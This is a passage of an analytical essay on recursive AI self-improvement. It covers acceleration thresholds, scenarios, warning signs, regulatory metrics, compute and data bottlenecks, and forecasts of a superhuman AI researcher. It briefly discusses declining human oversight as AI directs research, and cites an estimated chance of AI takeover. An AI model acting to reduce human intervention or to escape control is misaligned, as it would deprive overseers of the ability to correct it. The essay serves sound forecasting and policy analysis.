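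These estimates are too uncertain to rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods now cut the compute needed tenfold a year, rather than threefold. Changing only that figure would make $r$ about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If running these models has become a large part of research effort, then effort has more than tripled in a year, $r$ is below 1, and the threshold is higher.

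An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. The economists expect the benefit per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Whitfill and Cunningham considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but found none of the evidence overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Observers might not notice when the condition is met. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the loop as a series of development cycles and shows that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. For instance, if AI's own contribution adds 1% to progress and grows by a tenth in each cycle, it will still add less than 3% after ten cycles. Conversely, better-organised research can make progress fast without making it self-amplifying.

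Progress could also speed up a great deal even if the condition isn't met. The *Speed-up calculator* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much faster progress would go after AI takes over AI research, assuming no explosion and that compute keeps growing at a constant rate. Progress could speed up partly because automated researchers can increase in number and quality much faster than a human workforce can.

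### Three possible worlds

The table compares what might happen if specialised tools, hybrids under human direction, or general systems supplied most of the future gains.

| | Specialised tools lead | Hybrids under human direction lead | General systems lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Spurts that end when the easy gains run out | Faster, up to a limit set by the work people keep | Could keep accelerating |
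| Warning signs | New records on tasks with automatic scores | Rising uplift and more experiments per researcher | People intervene less, and AI chooses research directions |
| Companies at the frontier | Many | Several | Probably few |
| What regulators could measure | Compute saved by each improvement | Time people spend on each research task | Compute spent running AI researchers, and the share of advances they make |

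Specialised tools improve some algorithms and leave others alone, which limits how much they can speed up AI progress. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the compute. Making one of them ten times more efficient cuts the total compute to 55%, so the run becomes about 1.8 times more efficient. Further improvements to that process can't take the overall gain past 2 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

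General agents can have the same problem on tasks that are scored automatically. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, which saves people a lot of work, but its early picking rate is a poor guide to how well it will pick the apples higher up.

With hybrids, the work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If people always did 10% of the research process, AI could raise effective labour at most tenfold. With the same compute, that tenfold increase would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast. This would be a dramatic change, but the speedup couldn't compound indefinitely, because each improvement to the AI would matter less as people became the bottleneck.

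General systems could remove that limit by taking over the remaining 10%. Companies can also sell them, so better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. A tool that tunes a company's own training runs brings in no revenue directly. In 2025, Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates cover only software improvements, and growth in compute would add further progress.

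An AI system could lead AI research without being equally good at everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and points out that only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. Progress might therefore accelerate in algorithms, mathematics and software while messier fields barely changed. In that case, people who watched only the wider economy would miss the start of takeoff.

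**Warning signs.** Progress from specialised tools would be visible in public contests and published kernels, and most of it would be harmless by itself. Detecting the other two cases requires information from inside companies, and measuring the pace of progress may reveal a problem late. By Kwa's estimate, AI would double the pace of Anthropic's research only after more than 90% of the company's coding was automated. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling due to AI, also excludes gains from extra compute. If research compute grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, the combined input to research would be about five times as large, but AI's contribution would only just meet the threshold.

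Earlier signs would include fewer human corrections on long tasks and more research that begins with a model's idea. The hardest transition to detect is from a hybrid to a general system that directs itself, because both may use the same model. The two differ in how often people overrule the model and how much they contribute when they do.

Some warnings have already appeared. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a rating no released model had received before.

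Specialised tools would tend to spread progress across companies, as Hanson expected, because programs like TPE are free and competitors can copy a new optimiser or activation function once someone publishes it. Hybrids like AlphaEvolve need a strong model and people who know what to optimise. Klarna's use of AlphaEvolve shows that an AI company's customers can have both, provided the company lets them use its best models for this kind of work.

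If general systems are better at improving AI research, a company can keep its best model for its own researchers and use it to build the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that a small lead in technical skill could then become a large gap in capabilities and power. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert already sees two or three companies becoming an oligopoly. Theft could narrow the gap. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

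**What regulators could measure.** The economists listed data that AI companies could feasibly publish. The most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. There are no public data on how much companies spend running AI agents for research, although that spending may be the best measure of how far general systems are replacing human labour.

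Regulators could also learn how much research progress depends on labour and on compute. Companies could randomly give some teams extra people or AI agents and others extra compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, neither can replace the other.

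California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a cap on self-improving AI, which would require a workable definition of the term. A definition that covered all feedback from AI to AI research would include a program that tunes kernels. If the definition covered only fully autonomous research, the cap would apply after most of the acceleration had happened. A limit based on the share of research that AI directs would fall between the two, but companies would all have to measure that share in the same way.

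### Compute and friction

Greenblatt's formula lets labour keep speeding up research without more compute, but many critics doubt this is possible. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour could readily replace compute. In another, which accounted for experiments having to grow with frontier models, adding labour or compute helped little without more of the other. The data couldn't show which version was right.

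In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with as much total compute as a leading AI company but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. However, this doesn't follow if today's companies have just enough people to use all their compute. In that case, halving the staff would halve the number of experiments, but doubling the staff would add none.

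Companies can't free much compute by cutting back on final training runs. By one estimate that the economists cite, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Moving the remaining 10% to experiments would speed up research by only about 5% under Greenblatt's formula. New chips matter much more, since the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If compute is the bottleneck, takeoff can't be much faster than that growth, but it could still be fast by past standards. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

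Lambert raises a broader objection in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that recursive self-improvement has to meet three conditions: models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks friction will keep these conditions from being met. Adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more repetition and waste, so progress should be closer to linear than exponential.

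Evidence supports this friction. Engineers at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and agents at OpenAI often needed help with long tasks. But Lambert's third condition is stricter than necessary. In the economists' model, a loop can lose some efficiency in each round and still accelerate, as long as the gains exceed the losses. METR's finding that the pace doubled is hard to reconcile with progress along a single straight line, though it would fit a one-time move to a steeper line.

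### Data

Some of the strongest doubts about general systems concern data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports the view of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI. Reed argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating teams and running huge computer clusters. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, and some of it depends on studies that researchers haven't run yet. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail.

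Peter McIntyre's company builds training environments for several frontier developers. An environment is a simulated task in which a model can practise and earn rewards. McIntyre says a shortage of human expertise severely limits how fast people can make good ones. Environments that teach models to resist attacks, for example, need specialists who know how to attack models, and few are available.

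Tom Davidson, of Forethought, replies that AI researchers could find algorithms that learn from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that this is possible. An algorithm that quickly learned new digital skills might need only a small amount of real-world data to learn physical ones. Companies also have a strong incentive to solve the problem, and already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

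Davidson's reply depends on the kind of discovery that people have so far made better than machines. Reed expects automated researchers to be worst at inventing new approaches, which fits the record of earlier searches. But the data problem may be easier to solve for AI research, because a program can check most code, the experts already work at the companies, and each experiment produces a result that a model can learn from. The problem is more serious for the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that is good at everything.

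The disagreement is mostly about how long the necessary breakthroughs will take. Optimists expect them within months of automating research, while sceptics expect them in perhaps five or twenty years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was one of the sceptics in the article, but now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### Institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed at which people and organisations change limits how fast AI affects society. Transformer cites their case study of self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical concerns slow each round of learning.

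Their argument applies more to the effects of AI research outside an AI company than to the speed of research inside it. Hospitals, courts and schools change slowly, but an AI company can start using a new model the day training finishes. Progress inside the company may still be uneven. If AI stays much better at tasks with checkable answers, it could speed up the parts of AI research that have a dependable evaluator and leave the rest to people, as in a world of hybrids.

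Institutions can also slow the research itself. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures the economists cite. Delays in releasing models would reduce the revenue that pays for chips. Both obstacles would matter most if progress depends heavily on compute. If better algorithms alone could sustain acceleration, a company that already had enough chips could continue for some time without new data centres or customers. During that time, only direct limits on its research would slow it.

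### The latest forecasts

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Assuming that evaluations showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts hardly changed theirs.

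A year later, the AI Futures Project had not changed its dates much. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a new method for predicting when AI would automate coding. The method estimated how fast AI's uplift for software engineers was growing and extended the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group considers AI researchers superhuman once a company would rather rely entirely on them than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

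Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

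They used several methods to predict the date of a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
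| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods extend recent trends at the same few companies, and several use the same evidence. The February date comes from simulated histories that were very unlikely under the model. When a model fails to predict something so important, its assumptions may be wrong in ways that selecting the successful runs can't correct. The date also moves later if the runs must match the group's estimate of a smaller, 1.2-fold speedup in May. If Tadepalli is right that AI's labour explains only about 44% of the acceleration, the evidence for a date in early 2027 is weaker still.

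The forecasts also assume that general systems will acquire research taste, which Claude lacked when Anthropic compared it with researchers who had made good decisions. If this ability keeps improving with general capability, extending the trend is reasonable. But if people remain much better at choosing problems, uplift could keep rising for years while no company is willing to give up its human researchers.

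Other forecasters are more cautious about the date. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming development continues unchecked. A simpler model by Kwa in METR's *Notes*, from February 2026, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, but it predates the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, however, who long argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%.
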